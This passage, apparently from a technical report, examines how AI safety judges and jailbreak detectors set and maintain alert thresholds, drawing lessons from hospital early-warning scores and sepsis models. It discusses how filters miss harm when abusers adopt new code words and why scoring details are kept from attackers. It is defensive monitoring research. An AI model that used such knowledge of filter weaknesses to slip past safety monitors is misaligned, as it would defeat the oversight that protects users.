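|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Windowed perplexity | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

The rate exceeded 5% in 19 of the 20 combinations. Sampling error explains some of this, since each threshold came from only 200 prompts. Tehabsim and colleagues estimate that chance alone could push the rate to about 9%, but most of the rates were higher. On WildChat, another collection of real users' prompts, the rate also exceeded 5% in 19 of 20 combinations.

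Part of the problem for MTK and the linear probe is that their developers had used other Dolly prompts as examples of harmless text. The detectors gave Dolly prompts lower scores than real users' prompts, so the thresholds came out too low. But the windowed perplexity detector doesn't learn from Dolly, and its false-positive rate was still two to three times the target. The differences between real users' prompts and curated ones therefore affect detectors that work in very different ways.

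Recalibration solved most of the problem. When Tehabsim and colleagues set MTK's thresholds on about 1,000 harmless ToxicChat prompts, the false-positive rate on 500 other ToxicChat prompts was between 3.2% and 5.4%. MTK also had fewer false positives with ToxicChat calibration sets the same size as the Dolly one than with Dolly, so the improvement didn't come from the larger set. Thresholds also transferred better between ToxicChat and WildChat than from Dolly to either, though not perfectly.

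Returning to the 5% target required higher thresholds, which lowered detection rates. The linear probe's average detection rate for jailbreak prompts fell from 95% to 71% with Llama 2 and from 77% to 40% with Vicuna. With a 1% target, none of the four internal detectors caught more than 42% of jailbreak prompts on average, although their average AUROC was as high as 0.96. The detection rates with the Dolly thresholds had looked good partly because the detectors were flagging far more harmless prompts than intended.

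The running example has the same trade-off. When security professionals join the service and push up the scores of harmless conversations, raising the threshold to 59.9 brings the false-positive rate back from 2.3% to 1% but lowers recall from 80% to 69%. An operator who holds the false-positive rate constant accepts that any such change will alter the amount of harm missed instead.

Even small differences in the type of task can matter. Xiao (2026), in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, tested a filter that flags an AI email assistant's replies if they copy too much from earlier emails. Some copying is legitimate, since users may ask the assistant to quote a message or reuse a template. Xiao set the threshold with 192 legitimate replies from each of two assistants, using a rule that allowed at most three false alerts. The rule produced none, so at least the four highest scores were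 tied.

The filter flagged 7.8% of 192 new legitimate replies from one assistant and 35.9% of 192 from the other. The broad tasks were the same, but the wording of the requests and the format of the earlier emails were new. In a previous test by Xiao, where calibration and test replies shared request templates, the calibrated filter raised no false alerts.

The 192 calibration replies also came from only 24 request templates, eight from each. Replies to the same request tend to resemble each other, so the set contained much less information than 192 unrelated replies would. An operator has the same problem if a few heavy users wrote most of the calibration conversations. Sampling users first, and then one conversation from each, better shows how the threshold will perform on new users, although heavy users will still account for more of the live traffic.

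An overall false-positive rate can also hide large differences between groups of users. Suppose security professionals account for 5% of harmless conversations, and the threshold flags 12% of theirs but only 0.42% of everyone else's. The overall rate is still 1%. The operator could set a separate threshold for each group if it can identify the groups and has enough harmless conversations from each.

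### When the ranking fails as well

Resetting a threshold works only if the judge still ranks harmful items above harmless ones. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, show how a judge can keep a good ranking while its threshold becomes almost useless. They ran guard models on text that either followed or broke written rules, such as data protection requirements. They compared each model's usual threshold with one reset using ten labelled pairs of examples:

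| Judge | AUROC | F1 with usual threshold | F1 with reset threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 0.908 | 15.8 | 80.4 |
| WildGuard (7B) | 0.875 | 12.4 | 71.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 (1B) | 0.749 | 26.5 | 58.0 |
| General-purpose LLM (8B) | 0.901 | 83.1 | 81.7 |

Developers had trained the guard models on content such as violence and hate speech. The models probably gave most rule violations low scores, though higher than those for text that followed the rules. A new threshold was enough to make Qwen3Guard useful. The general-purpose LLM gained nothing from a new threshold because its usual one already suited the task.

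Sadhu and colleagues also built a probe and tested it on text from sources they had not used to build it. Its average AUROC was 0.73, compared with 0.85 when they built it with examples from the same source as the test text. They report that the probe's scoring method transfers between domains but its threshold does not. When they kept the threshold fixed, the false-positive rate at their operating point, which targets 95% recall, rose to between 77% and 94%.

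That range is weaker evidence against fixed thresholds than it appears. If scores follow two bell curves of equal width, a judge with an AUROC of 0.73 has to flag about 78% of harmless items to catch 95% of harmful ones, even with an ideal threshold. Much of the problem may therefore have been the probe's mediocre ranking. When every safety dataset or every compliance dataset was left out, the ranking was no better than chance, so no threshold could have helped.

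Zhang, Qiu and colleagues separate these two problems, which they call threshold shift and ranking collapse. They moved their image probes between two benchmarks, VSCBench and MSSBench, and kept the thresholds that gave a 5% false-positive rate on the original benchmark. On the new benchmark, false-positive rates ranged from 1.7% to 13.6% in one direction and from 55% to 79.5% in the other.

They then reset each threshold using harmless items from the new benchmark, and the rates returned to between 4.2% and 5.1%. This result was almost guaranteed, because they measured the rates on the same items they used to set the thresholds. Tehabsim and colleagues' result for MTK is better evidence, since it comes from separate prompts.

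Recall stayed very low at the reset thresholds, where the transferred probes caught only 6.4% to 14.4% of unsafe items on average. Even the best thresholds, chosen using the test answers, would have raised this to no more than 14.8%. Probes trained on the new benchmark caught at least 34%.

Flagging 5% of items at random would also give a 5% false-positive rate, and it would catch 5% of unsafe items. The transferred probes were not much better than that, even though their false-positive rates were on target. An operator who tracks only the false-positive rate can't tell a good filter from a nearly random one, but could do so by testing the filter on even a small labelled set of harmful items.

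### Why a fixed flag rate is different

Many operators don't have labels for recent traffic, so they fix the share of all conversations that the system flags. They sort the week's scores and set the threshold to flag the top 1%. When harm is rare, this is nearly the same as fixing the false-positive rate. In the running example, it gives a threshold of 55.4 instead of 54.9, with a false-positive rate of 0.92% and a recall of 79%.

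The objection is that a fixed flag rate can hide a real rise in harm. Suppose harmful conversations increase from 1,000 to 10,000 per million. The threshold rises to about 60.8 to keep the number of flags at 10,000, so recall falls to 67% and the number of missed harmful conversations rises from about 210 to 3,260. Reviewers would notice that two-thirds of the flags were now correct, up from one in 13, but a system that blocks automatically might have no reviewers.

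A fixed false-positive rate avoids this problem. If harmless conversations look the same as before, the threshold stays at 54.9 and recall stays at 80%. Total flags rise from 10,790 to 17,900, which is hard to miss. But if harmful conversations only double, total flags rise by 7%, which could pass for normal variation, even though precision nearly doubles from 7.4% to 13.8%.

To fix the false-positive rate, though, the operator has to know which conversations are harmless, which takes relatively few labels. The operator can draw 10,000 random conversations, sort them by score and have reviewers read only the top few hundred. After removing the harmful ones, the operator sets the threshold so that 1% of all the remaining conversations score above it. Reviewers can skip the lower scores because a few undetected harmful conversations there hardly affect the calculation. If harmful conversations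 become ten times as common, reviewers will find and remove more of them near the top of the list, so the increase won't push the threshold up.

Checking the rate afterwards is even easier. If reviewers read 500 randomly chosen conversations out of 10,790 flagged ones and find that 463 are harmless, then about 9,990 of all the flags are false. Dividing by the roughly one million harmless conversations gives a false-positive rate of 1.0%, with a sampling error of about 0.03 percentage points.

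Recall has no such shortcut, because nobody reads the missed conversations. When abusers adopt new code words, as in the earlier example, the false-positive rate stays at exactly 1% and total flags fall by less than 2%, from 10,790 to 10,620. But missed harmful conversations nearly double, from 200 to 370.

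## What hospitals learned from fixed alert thresholds

Hospitals can find out something that safety teams mostly can't, which is how much harm their alerts miss. When a patient collapses or needs intensive care, staff notice whether or not an alert fired. Hospitals have also used scores with fixed thresholds since the 1990s, while patients, treatments and software changed around them. Their records therefore test all three ways of keeping a threshold valid. (Doctors call recall "sensitivity" and precision "positive predictive value".)

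### One published table for every hospital

British hospitals once used several slightly different scores to watch for deteriorating patients, according to the review *Does the use of National Early Warning Scores (NEWS or NEWS2)*. In 2012 the Royal College of Physicians introduced a single score for all the hospitals. NHS England now requires the 2017 version, NEWS2, in ambulance services and acute hospitals.

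Staff measure a patient's vital signs, look up the points for each and add them. The Royal College of Physicians' *The NEWS scoring system* (2017) gives the points:

| Sign | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 12–20 | 9–11 | 21–24 | 8 or fewer, 25 or more |
| Oxygen saturation | 96% or more | 94–95% | 92–93% | 91% or less |
| Receiving extra oxygen | No | – | Yes | – |
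| Systolic blood pressure | 111–219 | 101–110 | 91–100 | 90 or less, 220 or more |
| Pulse per minute | 51–90 | 41–50, 91–110 | 111–130 | 40 or less, 131 or more |
| Consciousness | Alert | – | – | Confused or less than alert |
| Temperature (°C) | 36.1–38.0 | 35.1–36.0, 38.1–39.0 | 39.1 or more | 35.0 or less |

Some patients with chronic breathing problems have a separate oxygen scale. An alert patient might take 22 breaths a minute and have an oxygen saturation of 95% without extra oxygen, a blood pressure of 108, a pulse of 95 and a temperature of 38.4°C. None of these readings is alarming alone, but together they add up to 6 points.

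At a total score of 5, the key threshold, the college's *NEWS thresholds and triggers* (2017) calls for an urgent response by a clinician competent in treating acutely ill patients. *Clinical response to the NEWS trigger thresholds* (2017) adds checks at least every hour. At 7, the response team must also include staff with critical care skills. A score of 3 on any single sign also triggers an urgent ward review.

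The college says in its *NEWS2 executive summary* (2017) that hospitals should not modify the charts. According to OCB Media's NEWS2 training site, an adapted chart can't be called NEWS. These charts are the clearest example of a frozen judge because no vendor can retire a printed table, the same vital signs always give the same total, and a nurse who changes hospitals already knows what response a score of 5 requires.

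But the table doesn't fix how many alerts a hospital gets or how many of them matter. Pankhurst, Sapey and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of NEWS2 response thresholds in a retrospective observational study*, examined about 100,000 admissions to a Birmingham hospital. The hospital recorded NEWS2 but still based its alerts on an older score, so responses to NEWS2 hardly affected the results. They counted deaths and unplanned admissions to intensive care within 24 hours of a score, and left out patients whose doctors had decided against resuscitation. For recall and patients evaluated, they used each patient's first score of the day, while the last column counts every score:

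| Threshold | Recall | Patients evaluated per event | Alerts per 100 patients per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 55% | 84 | 65.3 |
| 5 | 46% | 52 | 37.6 |
| 7 | 26% | 25 | 12.9 |

At the official threshold of 5, NEWS2 missed more than half of the events, and only 1.9% of the patients it flagged had one. The false-positive rate was 5.2%, but precision was low mainly because events followed only 0.22% of first scores, not far from the 0.1% base rate in the running example. If every alert took a clinician an hour, the hospital would need 7.8 full-time clinicians per 100 occupied beds to answer them. Around the official thresholds, each extra 10 percentage points of recall doubled the number of alerts.

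*Real-world implementation of the National Early Warning Score-2* describes some hospitals that let senior ward nurses cancel the escalation, for example when a treatment plan is already in place. Nurses can also escalate a patient who scores below 5. The threshold used in practice therefore depends partly on the nurse, even though the published one stays the same. Similarly, bank examiners regard a scoring system with many overrides as having no real cut-off.

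### The Epic Sepsis Model before and during COVID-19

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 the health records company Epic released a model that predicts sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Unlike NEWS2, it is proprietary, so a nurse can't work out the score by hand.

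The first large outside evaluation of the Epic Sepsis Model, published in 2021, found that it performed poorly. Researchers applied a threshold of 6, within Epic's recommended range, to patients at Michigan Medicine, where 7% of hospitalisations involved sepsis. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports an AUROC of 0.63. At that threshold, the model flagged 18% of hospitalised patients but missed two-thirds of those with sepsis. These figures imply a precision of about 12%, or one correct flag in eight.

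Epic replied that a higher threshold would suit attending physicians and nurses. Raising the threshold would have reduced the number of alerts, but it couldn't have made them much more accurate. If scores followed two bell curves of equal width, with an AUROC of 0.63, cutting the false-positive rate from 17% to 5% would lower recall from 33% to about 12% and raise precision only to about 15%.

Then the patients changed. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted alerts at a threshold of 6, with at most one per patient per day. They compared the period three weeks before each health system's first COVID-19 case with the period three weeks after it:

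| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

In April 2020, the University of Michigan paused its alerts after nurses reported too many. Hospitals had 35% fewer patients but 43% more alerts, even though neither the model nor the threshold had changed. Cancelled operations had kept many healthier patients away, so those who remained were sicker on average.

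If hospitals had kept flagging the same share of patients as before, they would have had about 620 alerts a day instead of 1,363, but patients would have needed a higher score to trigger an alert just as more of them were in danger. Wong, Cao and colleagues didn't measure accuracy, so it is unknown how many of the extra alerts were correct. They also point out that even a correct alert might have been of little use, because many hospitals had designed their response around bacterial sepsis. Keeping a threshold's error rate steady therefore doesn't ensure that its alerts lead to the right action.

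### One recall target, four different thresholds

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a more flexible type of model, an ensemble of decision trees, and hospitals can tune it on their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on about 227,000 hospital visits at four US health systems. Each system had tuned the model locally. The researchers then found the score at which each one would catch 60% of sepsis cases:

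| Health system | Patients with sepsis | Threshold for 60% recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 17% | 13% |
| Oregon | 6.4% | 29 | 12% | 26% |
| Emory (Atlanta) | 3.5% | 37 | 6% | 25% |
| MetroHealth (Cleveland) | 1.8% | 35 | 4% | 20% |

The new version was clearly better than the old one, with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92 compared with 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients. But if Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases.

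The gap between 14 and 37 could have arisen even if the scores were well calibrated. A score of 20 could have meant the same risk everywhere, and Michigan's sepsis patients could still have had lower scores because their sepsis was harder to predict. Sepsis that begins after admission is harder to predict than sepsis that patients already have when they arrive, and less of Michigan's sepsis began in the emergency department. Because the model separates patients better at some hospitals than at others, a hospital group can't choose thresholds that give every site both the same recall and the same level of risk.

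How often a hospital scores its patients also affects how many it flags. The researchers counted a patient as flagged if any score crossed the threshold before sepsis began. The median patient had 93 scores at Michigan and 11 at MetroHealth. If each score had an independent 0.1% chance of a false flag, the chance of at least one would be about 1% for a patient with 11 scores and 9% for a patient with 93. Successive scores for the same patient are similar, so the real difference is smaller. If a safety team scores every message and acts on the highest score, long conversations will likewise get more false flags than short ones.

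The 60% recall also leaves out some patients. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour unless a blood count is available, so Wong, Currey and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without one. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan, and counting them as missed would lower its recall from 60% to 42%.

Finally, the alerts may have influenced the labels. The researchers identified sepsis partly from orders for antibiotics and lab cultures. An alert can prompt a doctor to place those orders, which makes the alert look correct. Sepsis rates stayed close to their historical levels after the switch, so the effect was probably small. A safety team can avoid a similar bias by hiding the judge's score from the people who label its flags.

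### Alert fatigue

Staff who get many false alerts may start to ignore alerts, including correct ones. Because of this alert fatigue, lowering a threshold can reduce the number of patients who get help. If a threshold catches 80% of cases but staff act on only half of the alerts, 40% of cases get a response. Raising the threshold so that it catches 60% of cases would increase that to 54% if staff then acted on 90% of the alerts.

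Hospitals can track fatigue through the override rate, the share of alerts that clinicians dismiss, but a high rate may also reflect good judgement. At the four health systems, one in every 21 to 35 alerts from the new Epic model was followed by sepsis within 12 hours. A nurse who dismissed every alert, expecting no sepsis in that time, would have been right 95% to 97% of the time. To tell fatigue from judgement, a hospital has to check how often staff dismiss correct alerts.

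Part of the burden comes from repeated alerts about the same patient. Wong, Currey and colleagues simulated a rule that silences further alerts for eight hours after the first. The rule cut the number of alerts substantially, but precision stayed low. They suggest a quick check by a bedside nurse or a team discussion to sort the true alerts from the false ones.

Noisy alerts may still be worth having. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies and found a 19% lower risk of death where emergency departments used sepsis alerts. Other improvements in sepsis care could explain part of that difference. The studies also covered many kinds of alert, so the result is weak evidence about any single model or threshold.

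### Net benefit

Medical researchers use decision curve analysis to ask whether an alert does more good than harm. They choose a probability $p$ at which a clinician would be just willing to act. Someone who would act at a 10% risk of sepsis accepts nine false alarms to find one case, so each false alarm costs a ninth as much as a found case is worth. With $n$ patients, $TP$ true alerts and $FP$ false ones,

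$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{TP}{n} - \frac{FP}{n} \times \frac{p}{1-p}$$

Of 1,000 Michigan patients, 41 would have sepsis, and the new Epic model at a threshold of 14 would flag 24.6 of them. It would also flag 163 (17%) of the other 959. At $p$ = 10%, the net benefit is 0.0246 − 0.163 / 9 = 0.0065, so the alerts are worth as much as finding 6.5 sepsis cases per 1,000 patients with no false alarms. Flagging nobody has a net benefit of zero, and flagging everybody has a net benefit of −0.066.

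An alert beats doing nothing only if its precision is higher than $p$, the lowest risk at which a clinician would act. Michigan's precision was 13%, so a clinician who would act only at a risk of 15% or more should turn these alerts off. Their net benefit at that $p$ is −0.004.

A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of $p$. For a model that predicts probabilities, the alert threshold changes with $p$. *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model* reports results for a model that predicts artery damage in children with Kawasaki disease. The model had a higher net benefit than treating everyone or treating no one when $p$ was between 1% and 28% in the internal test, but only between 7% and 22% at another hospital.

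The formula restates the cost rule using only true and false flags, which reviewers can count by reading flagged items. A team can therefore compare two judges on the same traffic without finding the harmful conversations that both missed. Net benefit doesn't measure how much harm remains, though, because it would fall whether attackers started to evade the filter or gave up.

### Models that ranked well while their risks drifted

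A hospital model can still rank patients well by risk after its probabilities have become inaccurate. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes two cases of this calibration drift. In the first, researchers built several models to predict acute kidney injury using 2003 data from US veterans' hospitals, then tested them on patients up to 2012. The AUROC stayed near 0.75 throughout, but the models increasingly overestimated risk. Kidney injuries had fallen from 7.7% to 6.2% of admissions, even though patients were older and more of them had diabetes or cancer.

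The second case is EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths after heart surgery. Between 2001 and 2011, it did this for more than 317,000 operations in Great Britain and Ireland:

| | Average predicted risk | Patients who died |
|---|---|---|
| Start of period | 5.6% | 4.1% |
| End of period | 7.6% | 2.8% |

The predictions rose while deaths fell, probably because surgeons took on riskier patients and care improved. If the model overestimated the odds by the same factor for everyone, a predicted risk of 10% at the end of the period meant a real risk of slightly under 4%. A hospital with a fixed cut-off of 10% would have been classifying much safer patients as high-risk.

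Hospitals have three main ways to update such a model. They can add a constant to everyone's log odds (intercept recalibration), rescale the log odds (as Platt scaling does), or refit the whole model. The Kawasaki researchers needed only the constant when artery damage affected 2.4% of patients in one city and 9.7% in the other.

Refitting is often not the safest choice. *A Transfer Learning Approach to Correct the Temporal Performance Drift* explains that it is rarely the first option in clinical use, because a model refitted on a small new dataset may learn that dataset's quirks. In *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*, Ma, Jia and Zhang found that adjusting the constant was more reliable than refitting when they had few recent outcomes and the error was similar across the scale. They also found that newer models weren't automatically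 better and that routine updates could make the results less stable. Their score came from surveys rather than hospital records, but AI safety teams also have few recent examples of harm.

A constant isn't enough if the relationship between the inputs and the outcome has changed. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* warns that researchers may then have to re-estimate the effects of individual inputs. A new kind of attack could change this relationship for an LLM judge, because wording that used to signal harm might no longer do so.

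There is no standard interval for refitting. *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* says the right frequency depends on how much new data is available and how much the updating method needs. It suggests updating the model when performance falls below a limit, for example when a measure of ranking worsens by more than 5%. That limit would have missed the problem with the kidney models because their ranking barely changed. A hospital that acts on predicted risk also needs a limit on calibration error.

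### Agreeing on an update in advance

Regulation may restrict changes to a hospital model even when it needs an update. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evaluates a medical device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. A significant change normally requires a new submission. Makers of AI devices can instead include a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews along with the device, and then make the changes in the plan without a new submission.

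The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan have three parts. The first describes each planned change. The second sets out how the maker will develop, test and release it, and the third assesses its benefits and risks. In an earlier version of this guidance, the FDA listed what the maker should settle beforehand, including:

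- which data it will use for retraining, and how it will keep the test data away from the developers
- what will trigger retraining or a new evaluation
- which results the updated model must achieve
- whether every hospital gets the same update
- how it will tell users, monitor the update and, if necessary, return to the previous version

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples resembles a safety team's problem. Software in an intensive care unit sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable, and its maker wants to retrain it to reduce false alarms. The plan allows the update if false alarms fall significantly and recall stays within a preset margin of the original device's recall. Comparing each version with the original keeps small losses from adding up. If the margin were two points and the maker compared each version only with the one before, five updates could lower recall by ten points.

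In another version of the example, retraining unexpectedly enables the software to predict instability before it begins. Although this is an improvement, the maker needs a new submission to advertise it because the plan included no test of such predictions. Makers must implement changes exactly as the plan specifies, as Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in a summary for lawyers. If a maker releases an update that failed the agreed tests, the FDA can treat the device as illegal to sell.

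Few makers have used these plans. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that only 43 of 794 AI devices authorised between 2023 and 2025 had one. The researchers could not identify what was holding makers back. There is therefore little experience to show whether the plans keep devices safe over many updates.

A safety team can adopt the method without a regulator. It could decide to replace its old judge with a new one only if false flags fall and recall on an anchor set drops by no more than five points. A smaller margin requires more labelled harmful items. If the two judges disagree on 10% of the items and their measured recall is equal, about 110 items are enough to rule out a five-point drop with 95% confidence. Ruling out a two-point drop takes about 680.

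### Patients don't try to avoid an alert

Patients have no reason to make a NEWS2 score of 6 look like a 4, so the Royal College of Physicians can publish the whole scoring table, and hospitals benefit from being able to check it. Publishing a safety filter's scoring table would show attackers which features to change and by how much. An operator can publish its policy and error rates, but it has good reason to keep the scoring details and the threshold private.

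Tests on past data are also more trustworthy for hospital alerts than for AI judges. The Birmingham researchers could use nine months of records to estimate how NEWS2 would perform the next year, provided that patients and care stayed similar. But an AI judge can pass every test in a change plan and still fail against a new method of attack.

Hospitals could pause the Epic model's alerts during COVID-19 because doctors and nurses were still watching the patients. Many AI services have nobody watching the conversations that a filter doesn't flag, so switching the filter off would leave them with little protection. A better emergency measure is to lower the threshold temporarily. In the earlier example of abusers adopting new code words, lowering it from 54.9 to 45 would raise recall from 63% to 84%, but produce nearly five times as many false flags. A team can include this measure in its change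 plan, which would need to specify who can lower the threshold, for how long, and who will review the extra flags.

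## What changes when the judge model or its prompt changes

Scores can also change while the conversations stay the same, because the operator has replaced the judge model, edited its prompt or altered a setting, which is called judge drift. Suppose a new version of the judge in the running example scores every conversation 5 points higher. At the threshold of 54.9, the false-positive rate rises from 1% to 2.3%, and precision falls from 7.4% to 3.7%. Recall rises from 80% to 88%, so a team that tracked only recall would think the judge had improved. Raising the threshold to 59.9 restores every earlier decision.

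Now suppose the new version keeps the same average and spread of scores for both groups but makes different mistakes. Within each group, its scores have a correlation of 0.8 with the old ones. The threshold of 54.9 still gives 9,990 false flags and 800 true ones, but about 6,200 of the false flags fall on conversations that the old judge let through. The new version also misses 72 harmful conversations that the old one caught, and catches 72 that the old one missed. No score mapping can restore the old decisions, because conversations with the same new score had many different old scores.

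If a change to the judge model or its prompt alters which messages are blocked but leaves the error rate the same, an operator who wants to hold that rate fixed doesn't need to adjust anything, but one who has to explain to users why a message that passed last week is blocked today still has a problem.

### Safety probes after a model update

The clearest safety evidence on model updates comes from probes. A probe reads an LLM's activations, so replacing the LLM changes the scores even if the probe stays the same. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) took probes that detect harmful prompts and set their thresholds to flag 1% of harmless ones. They then replaced each underlying model with an updated version and kept the probe and threshold. Across 18 comparisons, the false-positive rate at least doubled in ten and fell by at least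 half in one. In the worst case, the rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, which in the running example would mean about 151,000 false flags instead of 10,000.

The probes still ranked prompts almost exactly as well as before. AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 in each of the 18 comparisons, so a team that checked only AUROC would not have noticed a difference.

Most of the change in the false-positive rate came from a change in the scale of the scores. Shire and Kim predicted the new rate from only the mean and standard deviation of the new scores for harmless prompts. Their predictions were within a factor of 1.5 of the actual change in 90% of 63 tests, but in only 77% of the 22 tests where the rate had moved substantially. In the first nine comparisons, resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts brought the average rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times the target. This reset requires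 no new labels, but it doesn't measure recall.

It is less clear which updates are dangerous. Eight of the first nine comparisons went wrong but only three of the second nine. The kind of update may explain the difference, but the two batches also differed in how the models received the prompts.

A probe is also much simpler than a prompted judge. Its weights stay fixed during an update, whereas a new version of a prompted judge may interpret the rubric differently, respond to different details and assign scores differently. The most detailed evidence on such updates comes from outside AI safety.

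### Three upgrades of prompted judges

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three open-weight models score the same 348 research proposals. The proposals came from submissions to machine learning conferences, and human reviewers had already rated them and identified flaws. The study does not cover harmful content, but it distinguishes shifts in the scoring scale from changes in how items rank more carefully than the safety studies do.

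They describe a judge as forming assessments $z$ of several criteria, such as soundness and novelty, and turning them into a score:

$$s = g(w \cdot z + b)$$

Here $w$ is the weight on each criterion, $b$ is an offset and $g$ is an increasing function. A new version can change any of the three. If only $b$ changes, all scores move up or down together and the items keep their order. If $w$ changes, some items swap places. For example, a safety judge might start to weight technical detail more and stated intent less, which would raise the scores of some requests and lower others. If $g$ becomes nearly flat, the judge gives very different items nearly the same score.

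The three upgrades turned out very differently. Kendall's τ in the table measures how well the two versions agree on the order of the proposals, with 1 meaning the same order and 0 no relationship:

| Upgrade | Change in average score | Kendall's τ | Share of top 30% that changed | Pairs tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 SD more lenient | 0.61 | 37% | 18% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 SD harsher | 0.51 | 39% | 26% |
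| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 SD more lenient | 0.18 | 59% | 86% |

SD is the standard deviation of the scores. Newer versions were therefore not reliably harsher, though Zhang and Yang say people commonly assume they are when planning.

The main change for Qwen was that the zero point of its scale shifted. It scored both the table's proposals and a separate set of 48 anchors about 0.3 SD more leniently.

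Gemma's average score changed only slightly, but the new version was 0.80 SD harsher than the old one on the proposals that human reviewers had rated lowest and 0.43 SD more lenient on those they had rated highest. It also separated clean anchors from flawed ones far better, and its scores tracked the reviewers' soundness ratings best of all six judges. The new ranking was probably an improvement, so an operator would do better to adopt the new judge and choose a new threshold for it than to convert its scores to imitate the old judge's.

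The new version of Mistral lost its resolution, giving 93% of proposals the same score, so any threshold would flag either at most 7% of them or at least 93%. The judge still wrote a specific explanation for each proposal, and when asked only to list defects, it listed more for flawed anchors than for clean ones. An operator who spot-checked its explanations would have found nothing wrong. The same version kept its resolution on a set of code-review items, so a judge that works on one kind of content still has to be tested on another.

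Upgrades may not account for all the turnover in the table, because rerunning an unchanged judge also changes which proposals make the top 30%. A second run of the same version replaced between 3% and 38% of them. Zhang and Yang estimate that the upgrades added 12 percentage points to this turnover for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral. Those estimates imply total turnover of about 38%, 52% and 34%, which matches the table only for Qwen. The table's 59% for Mistral is especially unreliable because 86% of pairs are tied, so the rule for breaking ties largely determines which proposals make the top 30%.

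*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), an earlier study also outside safety, compared eight Qwen3 and MiniMax judges. Zhang and Yang report that accuracy clearly improved only between the smallest Qwen3 model and the next one, and not across successive MiniMax releases.

### Testing a new judge before it takes over

Zhang and Yang propose a test that takes about 200 calls to the judges. The operator has both versions score an anchor set that includes clean, flawed and ordinary items, and then asks three questions in order:

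1. Has the score collapsed? If more than half of the items get the same score, or the clean and flawed anchors are less than 0.30 SD apart, the operator should not deploy the new judge.
2. Has the order changed? If the two versions agree with each other less than each agrees with its own rerun, the operator should keep the old judge or rescore the items with the new one.
3. Has only the origin moved? If the versions make different decisions on more than 10% of anchors at the cut-off, the operator should fit a score mapping on the anchors.

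Old scores no longer trigger anything in a live safety filter, so "rescoring" mostly means having the new judge score a labelled set and choosing a threshold from the results.

They then tried the test on an upgrade they had not used to design it, from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. On the anchors, GPT-5.5 was 0.45 SD harsher than GPT-5.4 but still separated clean proposals from flawed ones well. The two versions put 12.5% of the anchors on opposite sides of the cut-off, so the test required a mapping between their scores. On 220 other proposals, GPT-5.5 was 0.73 SD harsher, and the versions disagreed at the cut-off on 33%. A mapping fitted on the anchors reduced that disagreement to 19%.

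Some of the remaining 19% comes from changes of order and from random variation between runs, which no mapping can remove. But the anchors also understated the shift, so the mapping probably corrected too little. A larger or more representative anchor set might have done better.

Switching from DeepSeek's flash model to its more capable pro model had the opposite effect, making the judge 0.42 SD more lenient. The test again indicated that a mapping was needed, but no mapping was tested. Replacing a judge with one from another model family was usually more disruptive than upgrading within a family. Average scores differed by up to 1.6 SD, and decisions at the cut-off differed on up to 59% of proposals. An operator whose provider retires a judge should expect a larger change from switching to a competitor's model than from staying with the same provider.

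The second question is too strict as written. In all four upgrades for which Zhang and Yang compared repeated runs on the anchors, the two versions agreed with each other less than either version agreed with its own reruns. These include the Qwen and GPT upgrades, which they treat as moved origins. For GPT the difference was small, with a τ of 0.85 between versions and 0.89 and 0.92 between reruns of the same version. An operator who applied the question literally would have to rescore after almost every upgrade, so the operator needs to decide how large a difference matters.

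The 10% limit in the third question doesn't suit a safety filter either. The proposals' cut-off lies near the middle of the scale, where many items can cross it. The judge in the running example flags only 1.1% of traffic. If an old and a new version each flagged that share, they would disagree on at most 2.2% of conversations, even with no flags in common. A safety team should instead measure what share of the flags changed, or apply the limit to an anchor set with many borderline items. The collapse check also needs such a set, because a good safety judge may correctly give most live conversations the same very low score.

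Zhang and Yang set the numerical limits after seeing some of their data and present them as a proposal. They found that about 24 anchors were enough for judges that still worked, if the set had fixed numbers of clean and flawed items. When they picked sets of eight anchors without regard to type, 62% of the sets lacked the items needed to check the separation.

### What calibration repaired in essay grading

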